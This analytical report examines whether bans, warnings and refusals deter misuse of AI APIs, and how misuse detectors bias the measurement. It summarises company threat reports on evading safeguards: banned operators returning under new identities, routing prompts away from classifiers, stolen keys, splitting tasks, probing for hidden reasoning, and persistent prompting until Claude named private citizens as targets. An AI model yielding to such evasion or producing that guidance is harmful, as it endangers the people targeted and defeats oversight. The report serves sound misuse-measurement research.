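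The evidence that harsher penalties work better is weak. Wikipedia users who received longer suspensions did not reoffend less, though worse offenders may have received the longer suspensions. In the Twitter experiment, the messages that stressed what users would lose in a suspension had the smallest effects, which were not distinguishable from zero. However, the differences between the six messages were small, so the experiment doesn't show that these losses are unimportant.

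Fear could still change behavior if a warning makes punishment seem more likely. Even when the penalty is mild, a warning shows people that the platform has noticed them and enforces its rules. The drivers in Říčany reacted this way, slowing down after a ticket but hardly responding to a larger fine. Hiding comments on Facebook had no effect, which is also consistent with this explanation because the commenters got no warning.

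The most direct evidence on perceived fairness comes from messages that suspended Wikipedia editors sent to moderators. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil searched these messages for apologies, confrontational questions such as "why was I blocked", and words such as "unjust". About 45% of the editors in their sample reoffended. The rate was lower among those who apologised and higher among those who challenged the moderators directly. It was also higher among those who called the suspension unfair, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053) and did not hold up when the researchers compared editors of similar age and activity.

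Editors were also less likely to reoffend when moderators shortened their suspensions. The median reduction was only 22 hours, so the researchers suggest that being heard mattered more than the time saved. But Wikipedia's moderators mostly grant appeals to people who admit fault and convincingly promise to behave. If moderators judge sincerity well, those people would reoffend less even if their appeals were denied. The researchers found that people who apologised were more likely to win their appeals, and offer this as evidence that the shortened suspensions were not simply mistakes. But it also makes it more plausible that moderators chose people who were already less likely to reoffend. The researchers describe their findings as correlations.

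Users often feel that moderation is unfair. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal, and only 18% agreed that it was appropriate. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) cites research in which being told about a removal and the moderators' reasons for it were key factors in whether users considered it fair. Explaining removals is therefore a plausible way to improve compliance, but users who feel fairly treated may still break the rules.

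Explanations are not always associated with better behaviour. In Zhou and colleagues' Reddit data, longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, especially after harmful or illegal content, while warm and positive wording was associated with less. They suggest that a long justification signals that the matter is serious and provokes a reaction. Moderators may also write longer messages to the most troublesome users, which would produce the same pattern.

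The Twitter experiment avoids that problem by randomly varying how legitimate the warning seemed. Its high-legitimacy message had the largest effect, perhaps a 15% to 20% reduction. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics quotes a polite version, in which the sender acknowledged the recipient's right to express themselves before mentioning suspension. In the low-legitimacy version, the sender admitted to not knowing much about Twitter. But the difference between the two was not statistically significant, and Yildirim and colleagues later recognised that the messages may also have varied in how "problematic" or "offensive" they made the conduct seem. The result suggests, but does not establish, that warnings work better when they seem fair.

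Some people may also change their behaviour for a simpler reason than either account gives. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that their warnings could have made recipients more attentive to their language without frightening them. They cite Twitter's test of a prompt that only asked people to reconsider a potentially offensive reply before posting it. About 34% of those who saw the prompt either reviewed the reply or did not send it, though the figure has no comparison group. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found that removal explanations often teach people a forum's norms. Someone who broke a rule out of ignorance may only need to be told what it is.

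## What do AI companies' own records show about people who come back?

The cases that AI companies choose to describe show that some banned users return, in one instance within days, but not what share of them do. The companies try to link accounts that belong to the same person, but outsiders mostly see only these cases and totals of banned accounts. Niverthi and colleagues could study ban evasion on Wikipedia because moderators there had recorded such links.

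### Why ban totals can't show deterrence

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. The table combines the July 2026, January 2026 and August 2025 editions of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* with an earlier version called *Platform Security* (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
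|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't mean that eight times as many people misused Claude or that earlier bans had failed.

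Part of the rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. Until August 2025, it described the bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy. Since January 2026, it has also cited its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which restricts where people may use Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether the earlier totals included bans on those grounds.

It also doesn't break the totals down by reason. Anthropic lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban, so a student in such a country who wanted help with an essay may count the same as someone who wanted ransomware. There is no separate figure for API customers, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't provide one because it covers only certain features of the Claude.ai chat service.

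The totals also count accounts rather than people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers the company's most notable recent cases, describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news.

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people in January and 900 of them never return. The other 100 keep opening new accounts, and by the end of June each has lost 26 accounts, including the first. The provider has then banned 3,500 accounts, 74% of which belonged to those 100 people. If it had recognised none of the new accounts, it would have reported only 1,000 bans while the same 100 people went on misusing the model. A rising total can therefore mean that more people are coming back or that the provider is catching more of those who do.

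Appeal figures don't help much to show whether banned users come back, because they don't cover what users did after the decision. A low number of appeals is also weak evidence that the bans were correct, since people who run networks of fake accounts have little reason to appeal. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled in early 2026, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes, including suspending whole companies, or because it reviewed appeals more generously.

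### A second account that OpenAI missed

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after an automated flag and human review. The account belonged to the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described what happened after the ban in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violating its policy on violent activities. The system missed the attacker's second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public and then passed to the police. The company promised to improve detection and prioritise the most dangerous offenders.

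O'Leary presents the second account as a failure of the system for catching returning users, which implies that the attacker used it after the ban. But the letter doesn't date the account or describe what the attacker did with it. The case therefore shows that a banned person can regain access without the provider noticing, but not that this person kept breaking the rules. Before the attack, OpenAI's records would have made the ban look completely successful.

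### Groups that came back and worked differently

OpenAI has described at least two influence operations as "recidivist", meaning that they resumed after it had acted against them. One is STORM-2035, which *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists under that label. The other is a Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News, which produced material for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK. OpenAI first reported on it in October 2024. A year later, *Operation “Stop News”* (OpenAI, 2025) described more banned accounts linked to it.

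The operators had previously generated an unusual number of images with OpenAI's models, but now they mostly generated text, including scripts for short videos. They also tried to make the videos with other companies' AI tools. VIGINUM, a French government agency, likewise observed that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it.

The bans may have contributed to this change, but so may the publicity, other companies' actions, or the operators' growing interest in video. An analyst who counted only image requests to OpenAI would have seen a large improvement, even though the group was still producing propaganda.

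OpenAI could recognise the operation partly because it still used websites posing as the same outlets. A group that replaced its websites as well as its accounts might have looked new. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a different operation as previously unreported, but sensibly added "to the best of our knowledge".

Companies can sometimes track misuse across providers. Anthropic found a person producing coordinated political posts in Kenya after OpenAI sent it a tip about repeat misuse on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic doesn't say whether this person turned to Claude because of a ban, which would be displacement, or had been using both companies' models all along.

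The best-documented return involves a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have changed how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

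Anthropic traced the request to the platform, banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried its traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through partner companies with zero-data-retention arrangements.

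The sanctions did change where the platform sent its prompts. Its developer had already begun using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After the bans, the developer modified the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and tested it to make sure that prompts Claude normally rejected never reached Claude. Anthropic's logs could therefore have shown fewer prohibited requests from the platform even though the scientists were still making them. Anthropic discovered this displacement only because the developer used Claude to write much of the code.

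### Networks that replace banned accounts

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many run by commercial services that resell access to AI models.

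Banning one of a reseller's accounts has little effect on the people behind it, because the reseller replaces the account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The operator of such a network doesn't need to come back after a ban, because most of its accounts are still open.

All three companies appeared again in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026, compared with 3.4 million in the February report. For DeepSeek, it counted 12.1 million in two weeks of July, compared with about 150,000 in February. These figures don't show that the bans backfired, because the February report doesn't give the period its totals cover and Anthropic may have become better at recognising the traffic.

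The clearest reaction to a ban came from Alibaba, which used two large pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. A study that followed only the first pool would have shown misuse stopping permanently on the day of the ban.

Anthropic says it now tries to attribute the accounts in these networks to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. If the attribution is right, the company can also better measure what happens after a sanction, by adding up an organisation's traffic across all its known accounts. But some accounts have many users. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Nobody could tell from the account's records alone which of those customers stopped after a ban and which went to another reseller.

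Replacing thousands of accounts presumably takes time and money, so bans may limit how much such a company can extract, even if they don't deter it.

### What do users do after a refusal?

A refusal leaves the account open, so a provider can see what the user does next without linking two accounts. Researchers can do the same with public chat logs. Zeng and colleagues found that hostile messages were more common after refusals, but they counted insults and threats together with jailbreak attempts, so their figures don't measure how often users tried again to get the answer the model had refused to give.

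Anthropic's September report describes several users who did try again, with varying results:

- A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.
- The developer of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after refusals, but kept working towards the same capability.
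- A user linked to a Chinese security agency asked for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but further prompting produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

The refusal seems to have made the output less dangerous in the first case, but it only delayed the user in the last. A provider that recorded only whether each user tried again would miss this difference.

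Refusals can also push people towards weaker models. One researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its more capable models, so the researcher used only its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that those models provided mostly clerical help. The blocks probably reduced how much Claude contributed to the project, but they did not deter the researcher from continuing it.

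Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract cybersecurity capabilities from Anthropic's Fable model and eventually gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If Anthropic had looked only at Fable's logs, it might have concluded that the safeguards had made Zhipu stop altogether.

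Users looking for a way round an AI model's limits can learn from refusals where those limits are, just as honest customers may learn from warnings. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which ones would reveal the model's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the successful approaches in a larger campaign.

These threat reports don't show how people usually react. A user who asks for malware once and gives up after a refusal is unlikely to appear in them, because there is nothing further to investigate. The users who do appear had reasons to persist, and many were doing paid work for a government or a company.

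### From individual cases to a rate of return

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", and OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) also describes its cases as a selection. Choosing notable cases probably makes banned users look more persistent than they are. But the reports also leave out everyone who returned without being noticed, which makes banned users look less persistent. We can't tell from the published cases which error is larger.

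A provider could calculate how many of the people it bans it later links to another account. If every link is correct, that figure depends on both how many people return and how many of them the provider catches:

recorded return rate = true return rate × share of returning people detected

If a provider bans 10,000 people and links 200 of them to new accounts, its recorded return rate is 2%. The true rate is 2.5% if the provider detects 80% of the people who return, but 20% if it detects only 10%, which is Reddit's figure for its own moderators. The provider can't learn what share it misses just by counting the people it catches. OpenAI learned that it had missed a returning user in the Tumbler Ridge case because it received a name from outside its own systems.

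Even the true return rate would not measure deterrence. Someone who opens a new account after a ban has broken the rule against evading bans, but may have stopped doing whatever led to the ban. A person banned for generating spam who now uses a second account for homework would be counted the same as one who goes back to generating spam.

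## Where do API users differ from forum users, and which assumptions fail?

The forum studies mostly tracked each person under a single account name. They assumed that the same person used the account before and after the sanction, that this person knew about the sanction, and that sanctioning one account didn't affect others. An analyst studying an AI API can't rely on any of these assumptions. Some of the differences make sanctions seem to deter misuse more than they do, while others hide a real effect.

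### One account can stand for thousands of people

A within-user design works because much of what makes a person likely to offend stays the same from week to week. This assumption can fail when the "user" is a firm with thousands of customers, because a warning can change who those customers are.

Suppose the homework app has 2,000 pupils who send 60 flagged requests a week, 50 of them from the same three pupils. After a warning, the firm expels the three and the count falls to 10. The 83% fall measures the firm's response but greatly overstates deterrence among the pupils, since the other 1,997 behave as before.

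The firm could also get a similar fall without expelling anyone. OpenAI suggests that customers screen content with its free moderation tool, or replace free text with a menu of permitted choices. Pupils might keep typing the same questions, but the firm's software would block those questions before they reached the model.

Growth causes the opposite error, making a warning seem to have backfired. If the app doubles its number of pupils in the month after a warning, flagged requests may double too. Counting flagged requests per active pupil would correct for this, if the firm sends safety identifiers.

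Sometimes the people typing into an app built on an API are the victims of the misuse, and a study of end users would follow them instead of the offender. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 people talked to these personas in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and the fraud was not visible in any single conversation.

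An account's traffic may also include requests from a thief, because anyone who obtains a firm's secret key can send requests that appear to come from the firm. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using a purpose-built tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. If a provider warns the owner of a stolen key, the owner can cancel it, which immediately stops the misuse of that key. An analyst might then credit the warning with reforming a customer who had done nothing wrong, even though the thief had simply switched to another key.

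### Software that keeps running

API requests often come from programs that nobody is watching, whereas the author of a deleted Facebook comment is often still looking at the screen. The Bangladeshi propagandist with 29 accounts used a script to request 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time from Claude. A Chinese-speaking espionage group that Anthropic investigated had 13 AI agents collecting documents on a schedule, and parts of its operation kept running while the owners were away.

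Suppose a script sends 40 flagged requests a day. The provider emails a warning early on Monday, and the owner reads it on Thursday morning and shuts the script down right then. Flagged requests fall 57%, from 280 in the week before the warning to 120 in the week after. The owner stopped completely after reading the warning, but the delay makes the warning look much less effective.

When a script sends the requests, a change in violations after a block can be mistaken for the user's response to it. If the script can't handle the error message, one block may crash it, and misuse will stop until somebody fixes the bug. If the script automatically resends failed requests, one block may produce fifty more violations. The user may appear to be obeying in the first case and defying the block in the second, but nobody has made a decision in either.

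Automation also makes estimates seem more precise than they are. A thousand requests from one script may reflect a single decision to run it. Treating them as a thousand separate choices makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

### When sanctioning one account changes another

Comparing Ann with Ben on ChangeMyView makes sense only if sanctioning Ann doesn't change what Ben does. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference. Interference is a minor worry when the two are strangers on a forum, but two API accounts may belong to the same actor, so sanctioning one may change how the other is used.

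Suppose an actor sends 50 flagged requests a week through each of two accounts. The provider warns the first account, and the actor moves 40 of its requests to the second. The first account falls from 50 to 10 and the second rises from 50 to 90. If the analyst uses the second account as a control, the estimated effect is:

(10 − 50) − (90 − 50) = −80

The actor sent 100 flagged requests before the warning and 100 after it, so the true effect on total misuse is zero. Measuring the first account alone would have given an estimated effect of −40 requests, so adding the control doubled the error from 40 requests to 80.

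If the warning instead frightens the actor into abandoning both accounts, it ends the misuse. But the calculation becomes (0 − 50) − (0 − 50), which is also zero, so the study finds no effect.

Matching can make interference worse, because the unwarned account that most resembles a warned one may well belong to the same actor and run the same script. A large, unmatched control group reduces the error. If the owners of 100 warned accounts each move 40 requests onto a pool of 10,000 controls, the average control rises by only 0.4 requests. The estimated effect is then −40.4 requests per account, instead of the −80 found when each warned account is matched to its owner's other account, but total misuse hasn't changed in either case.

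Actors do move their traffic in this way, as Alibaba did when it lost its first pool of accounts. They may also divide the work so that their accounts have little in common. Nimmo and colleagues describe a cluster of Korean-language ChatGPT accounts that each seemed to have its own speciality, such as browser extensions or server configuration. Many were active during the same narrow periods, but an analyst comparing only the content of their requests could easily take them for unrelated customers.

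One operation can also use several of a provider's products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and the API to automate conversations with victims. If OpenAI had sanctioned only the API customer, the scammers could have done more of the work by hand in ChatGPT, and a study of API traffic would have missed that shift.

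### Anger fades, but tasks get finished

People on forums write for an audience, so removing a comment takes away its readers, may embarrass its author and can end a quarrel. Someone who asks a model for a phishing email has no audience for the request and no reputation among other users to protect. Any part of forum moderation's effect that depends on embarrassment or on ending quarrels is therefore unlikely to carry over to API users.

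An angry forum user may calm down within hours, but an API user with a task to complete may keep misusing the model at the same rate until the task is done, and then stop.

An API user can finish a task before the provider reacts. One customer of a reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work, which focused on weakening the virus. If Anthropic had sent a warning the next day, it would have looked completely effective because the draft was already finished.

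Longer tasks cause a less obvious error. Suppose a provider warns 1,000 accounts that each send 10 flagged requests a week, and all of them ignore the warning. Each account has a one in four chance of finishing its task in any week, and doesn't start another after that. The expected results are as follows.

| Weeks after the warning | Accounts still working | Flagged requests per account | Apparent reduction |
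|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 563 | 5.6 | 44% |
| 4 | 316 | 3.2 | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 1.0 | 90% |

The longer the analyst follows the accounts, the more effective the warning seems. The chance variation described earlier instead produces the whole fall in the first week. Longer follow-up helps show whether deterrence lasts, but here it also makes the error larger.

A control group would remove the error only if its members were at the same stage of similar tasks. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, while the grant application took an hour. Matching the two users on their first hour of flagged requests would do little to predict when either would finish.

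### Leaving costs little and leaves no trace

Someone who leaves ChangeMyView loses the people they argue with there, but an API customer may be able to get much the same service from another provider by changing a few lines of code. The first provider then sees only that the requests have stopped.

A user who stops sending requests after a refusal, even for two weeks, may still be pursuing the same project. OpenAI describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the user stopped sending requests. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the report broadly followed the structure of the plan the model had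 refused to work on.

OpenAI then found social media posts that matched the report, though hardly anyone had read them. If the user had asked someone else to edit the report, OpenAI's logs would have shown the model refusing a request and the user complying from then on.

In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that Nimmo and colleagues link to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. As with the Kenyan political posts, it is unclear whether a ban prompted the actor to use Claude.

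After a ban, misuse can continue on downloadable models, where no provider can see it. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, which monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant from developing the software with Claude. But the finished platform used models running on local computers, so the ban did not stop anyone from using it.

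In all these cases, the provider's logs overstate the fall in total misuse, though they may correctly measure the fall on its own service.

### When stopping is a loss

A forum loses little when someone stops posting insults. But AI companies flag some requests from people doing useful work, and a warning that discourages those people does harm.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In a separate case, a researcher hoping to develop painkillers and antidepressants used Claude to catalogue venom toxins, but the catalogue also covered molecules that could cause paralysis. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work.

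Suppose a provider flags 100 requests a week, of which 60 are misuse and 40 are legitimate. After it sends warnings, misuse falls to 55 requests and legitimate use to 15. The provider reports a 30% fall in flagged requests, but misuse has fallen by only 8% and legitimate use by 63%. Honest users might well react more strongly than criminals, since they may have a job or a product that depends on keeping the account.

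A legitimate user's record can also improve without any change in behaviour. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes some safeguards for vetted security professionals. A penetration tester, who attacks systems with their owners' permission, might join after a series of blocks, then send the same requests and have fewer of them blocked. An analyst who counted blocks would wrongly conclude that the tester's behaviour had changed.

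### How far do the forum findings carry over?

That depends on who is misusing the API.

A curious individual might ask for ransomware just to see what the model will say. This person is most like Facebook's first offenders and Reddit users who learn a rule when a post is removed. A clear warning will probably reduce this kind of misuse too, but the size of the effect is harder to predict because part of the effect on Facebook may have come from people withdrawing from arguments.

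A customer with a careless product, such as a homework app that doesn't screen its users, has a strong reason to cooperate because it needs the API. The company cars in Říčany, where driving improved more slowly after a ticket than it did in private cars, are a better guide here than any forum. A warning may work very well on such a customer, but it would work by changing the product, so we would learn little about whether the customer's users had been deterred.

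Criminal groups differ even more from the users in the forum studies. The romance scammers whom OpenAI banned had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising staff, and calculated how much money to take from each victim. A group like that can give a banned worker another account. Wikipedia's ban evaders resemble these groups more than Facebook's first offenders do, though the evaders generally had less money at stake. Such a group may mainly learn from a warning that the provider has noticed it.

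State-backed teams may plan for sanctions before they receive any. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. These people's report on running Facebook accounts recommended creating backups and keeping the accounts' activities separate so Facebook would not notice the coordination. If a team treats losing accounts as routine, another ban is unlikely to deter it, and its staff presumably suffer no personal penalty.

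But not everyone who works for a government belongs to such a team. Nimmo and colleagues found that several ChatGPT users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies seemed to be using it on their own, not because their institution had adopted it. An official who tries ChatGPT on their own initiative may be as easy to discourage as any other curious user.

A single average for all these people can be misleading. Suppose a provider warns 90 curious individuals, who each send 2 flagged requests a week, and 10 accounts belonging to a criminal group, which each send 100. The individuals all stop and the group carries on. In that case, 90% of the warned accounts have stopped, but weekly flagged requests have fallen by only 15%, from 1,180 to 1,000.

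Reporting results separately for each type would help, but the types are hard to tell apart. Anthropic says that the sophistication of a cyber operation no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI lets one person do what once took a skilled team. Many requests are also ambiguous. Nimmo and colleagues report that when a model refused to write malware for one Russian-speaking developer, the developer asked for harmless-looking components instead and probably assembled them elsewhere.

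Severity may be easier to record than motive. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only a subset of its bans. If a provider scored warned accounts the same way, it could check whether warnings worked only on the least dangerous users. The score would still describe what people had done and not why, so a reckless student might score as high as a professional criminal.

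### Why API users can be easier to follow

A provider has better information about some of these users than any of the forum researchers had. Reddit's users are anonymous and can open new accounts for free. API customers usually pay, and payments can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. For example, Anthropic noticed that the accounts in DeepSeek's distillation campaign shared payment methods, and it used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers.

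A provider also handles every request, including those it doesn't flag. If it keeps the logs, it has a record similar to that of the speed cameras in Říčany, and can see whether a warned customer has moved to safer work or only to requests just below the threshold. This record is incomplete for customers with zero data retention, and it ends when the customer leaves. A forum's operator sees what people post, but not the drafts they discard or the questions they ask in private.

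Identity checks could help providers the most in tracking what people do after a ban. If every customer had to show a passport, a provider could connect a banned person's second account to the first. It could then follow the person instead of the account, keep both accounts in the same comparison group, and avoid mistaking a change of account for reform. The necessary records already exist for some users. Anthropic uses the company Persona to hold identity documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look up the verification records when needed, such as to review an appeal.

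The Cyber Verification Program provides the most complete information. Individuals must have government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data. Members would be easy to study, but people who volunteer for this much scrutiny are probably among the least likely to misuse the model.

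Most users face lighter checks. In April 2026, TechRadar reported that Anthropic would require identification for "certain capabilities", and quoted the company as saying it was introducing the requirement for a few uses. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company "occasionally" asks users to verify their identity.

Anthropic can demand identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. The users who remain were willing and able to identify themselves, so they may be less committed to misuse than those who left. Showing a passport may also make people more careful, because they know the provider can now identify them. If a user receives a warning and a demand for identification together, an analyst can't tell which one changed the user's behaviour.

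Determined criminals can sometimes defeat identity checks. One Russian-speaking group used automated tools to pass them on exchanges and online marketplaces. It also sent victims to fake verification pages that passed their details to the real service, then took over the verified session. These checks protected other services, but the same methods might work against checks on Claude accounts.

Even a genuine passport identifies only the account holder. OpenAI advises API customers to make their own users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further, but it leaves the decision to the customer. The provider could therefore know who owns the homework app without knowing which pupils use it.

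Better records therefore help most with curious individuals and ordinary businesses, whose behaviour the earlier studies already predict best, and least with organised groups, which have the motive and the means to keep their accounts from being linked.

The table shows the likely errors in comparing flagged requests before and after a sanction, with other accounts as controls where the design requires them.

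| Difference from a forum | Assumption that fails | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The customer expels or filters some of its end users | The same people use the account, and their attempts reach the provider | Overstates deterrence among end users |
| The customer gains end users after the warning | The number of people using the account stays the same | Understates deterrence |
| A thief uses a stolen key | The account's owner committed the misuse | Overstates deterrence |
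| Software keeps running after an unread warning | The user knows about the sanction | Understates deterrence until someone reads the warning |
| A block crashes a script, or the script resends the request | Each change in the count reflects a person's choice | Overstates deterrence after a crash, understates it after automatic retries |
| One actor holds both the sanctioned account and a control | Sanctioning one account leaves the other unchanged | Overstates deterrence if misuse moves to the control, understates it if the actor abandons both |
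| Misuse serves a task that comes to an end | Misuse would have continued without the sanction | Overstates deterrence, by more as time passes |
| Other providers and downloadable models are available | Misuse that disappears from the logs has stopped | Overstates the fall in total misuse |
| Some flagged work is legitimate | Every flagged request that disappears is a benefit | Overstates the benefit and hides the cost |
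| An identity check accompanies the warning | Only the warning changed, and the same users remain | Probably overstates the warning's effect |

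## How can later misuse be measured when the detector also triggers the sanction?

An AI company normally counts misuse with the same software that triggers its sanctions. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers and human review both to detect violations and to enforce its policy. Any classifier misses some misuse, and a warning can change how much it misses. If the warned customer leaves, the classifier has no further activity to check. A misuse classifier therefore rarely measures customers the same way before and after a warning, whereas the cameras in Říčany timed every car the same way, whether or not its owner had received a ticket.

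### Misuse and the chance of catching it

Leaving false alarms aside for now, the number of violations in a provider's logs is:

recorded misuse = true misuse × chance of detection

A warning can affect both terms on the right. In the first row of this invented example, the user misuses the model a little less after a warning and hides the misuse much better. In the second, the user cuts back more, but the provider watches the account more closely.

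| After the warning | True misuse per week | Chance of detection | Recorded misuse per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user hides misuse | 10 → 8 (−20%) | 60% → 30% | 6 → 2.4 (−60%) |
| The provider watches more closely | 10 → 6 (−40%) | 40% → 80% | 4 → 4.8 (+20%) |

The more effective warning looks like a failure, and the less effective one looks three times as good as it was.

A classifier that misses some misuse can still measure the percentage change between two periods correctly, as long as it misses the same share in both. For example, it could catch only 30% of violations in each period. If the detection rate changes, the recorded change is the true change multiplied by the change in detection. In the first row, misuse falls to 0.8 of its earlier level and detection falls to 0.5 of its earlier level, so recorded misuse falls to 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, of its earlier level.

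Even a randomised control group doesn't remove this error. Only the warned users know the provider noticed them, so they have more reason to hide. The provider also has more reason to watch them.

### Why detection changes

OpenAI may apply additional monitoring or stricter blocking to accounts that reach certain risk thresholds, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitors more context. A customer who sends the same requests as before could therefore have more of them blocked.

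Users can also lower the chance of detection by splitting a task into steps that look harmless. According to the system card, they may spread these steps across several sessions, accounts and products.

Detection can also change for reasons unrelated to the warning. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who switched from Sol to Astra in the week of a warning but kept sending the same requests might see refusals of such requests rise by a quarter. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

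Those refusals of harmless requests matter because they enter the count too:

recorded flags = true misuse × detection rate + harmless requests × false-positive rate

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. On invented English test cases, it flagged 88.6% of the harmful ones and 1.3% of the harmless ones. Suppose a customer whose traffic has the same error rates sends 100 harmful requests and 9,900 harmless ones. The classifier flags about 89 of the harmful requests and 129 of the harmless ones. If the customer then halves its harmful requests, total flags drop by only about 20%, from about 217 to 173, because the harmless requests are still flagged at the same rate.

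The false-positive rate also depends on what users ask about. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% in a harder one. If a drug company's chemists moved on to more advanced work just after a warning, the company could be flagged more often and appear to have defied the warning.

Outsiders can't correct for any of this. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tests such detectors, but without access to the leading AI companies' monitoring systems. Even a company's own test results are a poor substitute for the detection rate in the equation. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on a deliberately difficult mix of borderline, previously investigated and invented cases, but an analyst needs the share of warned users' real misuse that the monitor catches, before and after the warning. NIST (2026), the US standards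 agency, describes validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release as still at an early stage.

### Customers who stop using the account

Suppose a provider immediately warns 1,000 offending accounts chosen at random and leaves 1,000 similar accounts unwarned for now. A month later, the two groups compare as follows.

| | Warned | Not yet warned |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
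| Still active | 700 | 900 |
| Active and misusing the model | 98 (14% of active) | 180 (20% of active) |

The warning drove some customers away and, as on ChangeMyView, the rate may have fallen from 20% to 14% only because the worst offenders left.

Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, studied whether Job Corps, an American training programme, raised wages. He could observe wages only for people with jobs, and the programme itself affected who had one. His method gives the highest and lowest effects that the data allow for people whose wages would be observed with or without the programme. In a study of warnings, the equivalent group is the accounts that would stay active whether or not they were warned.

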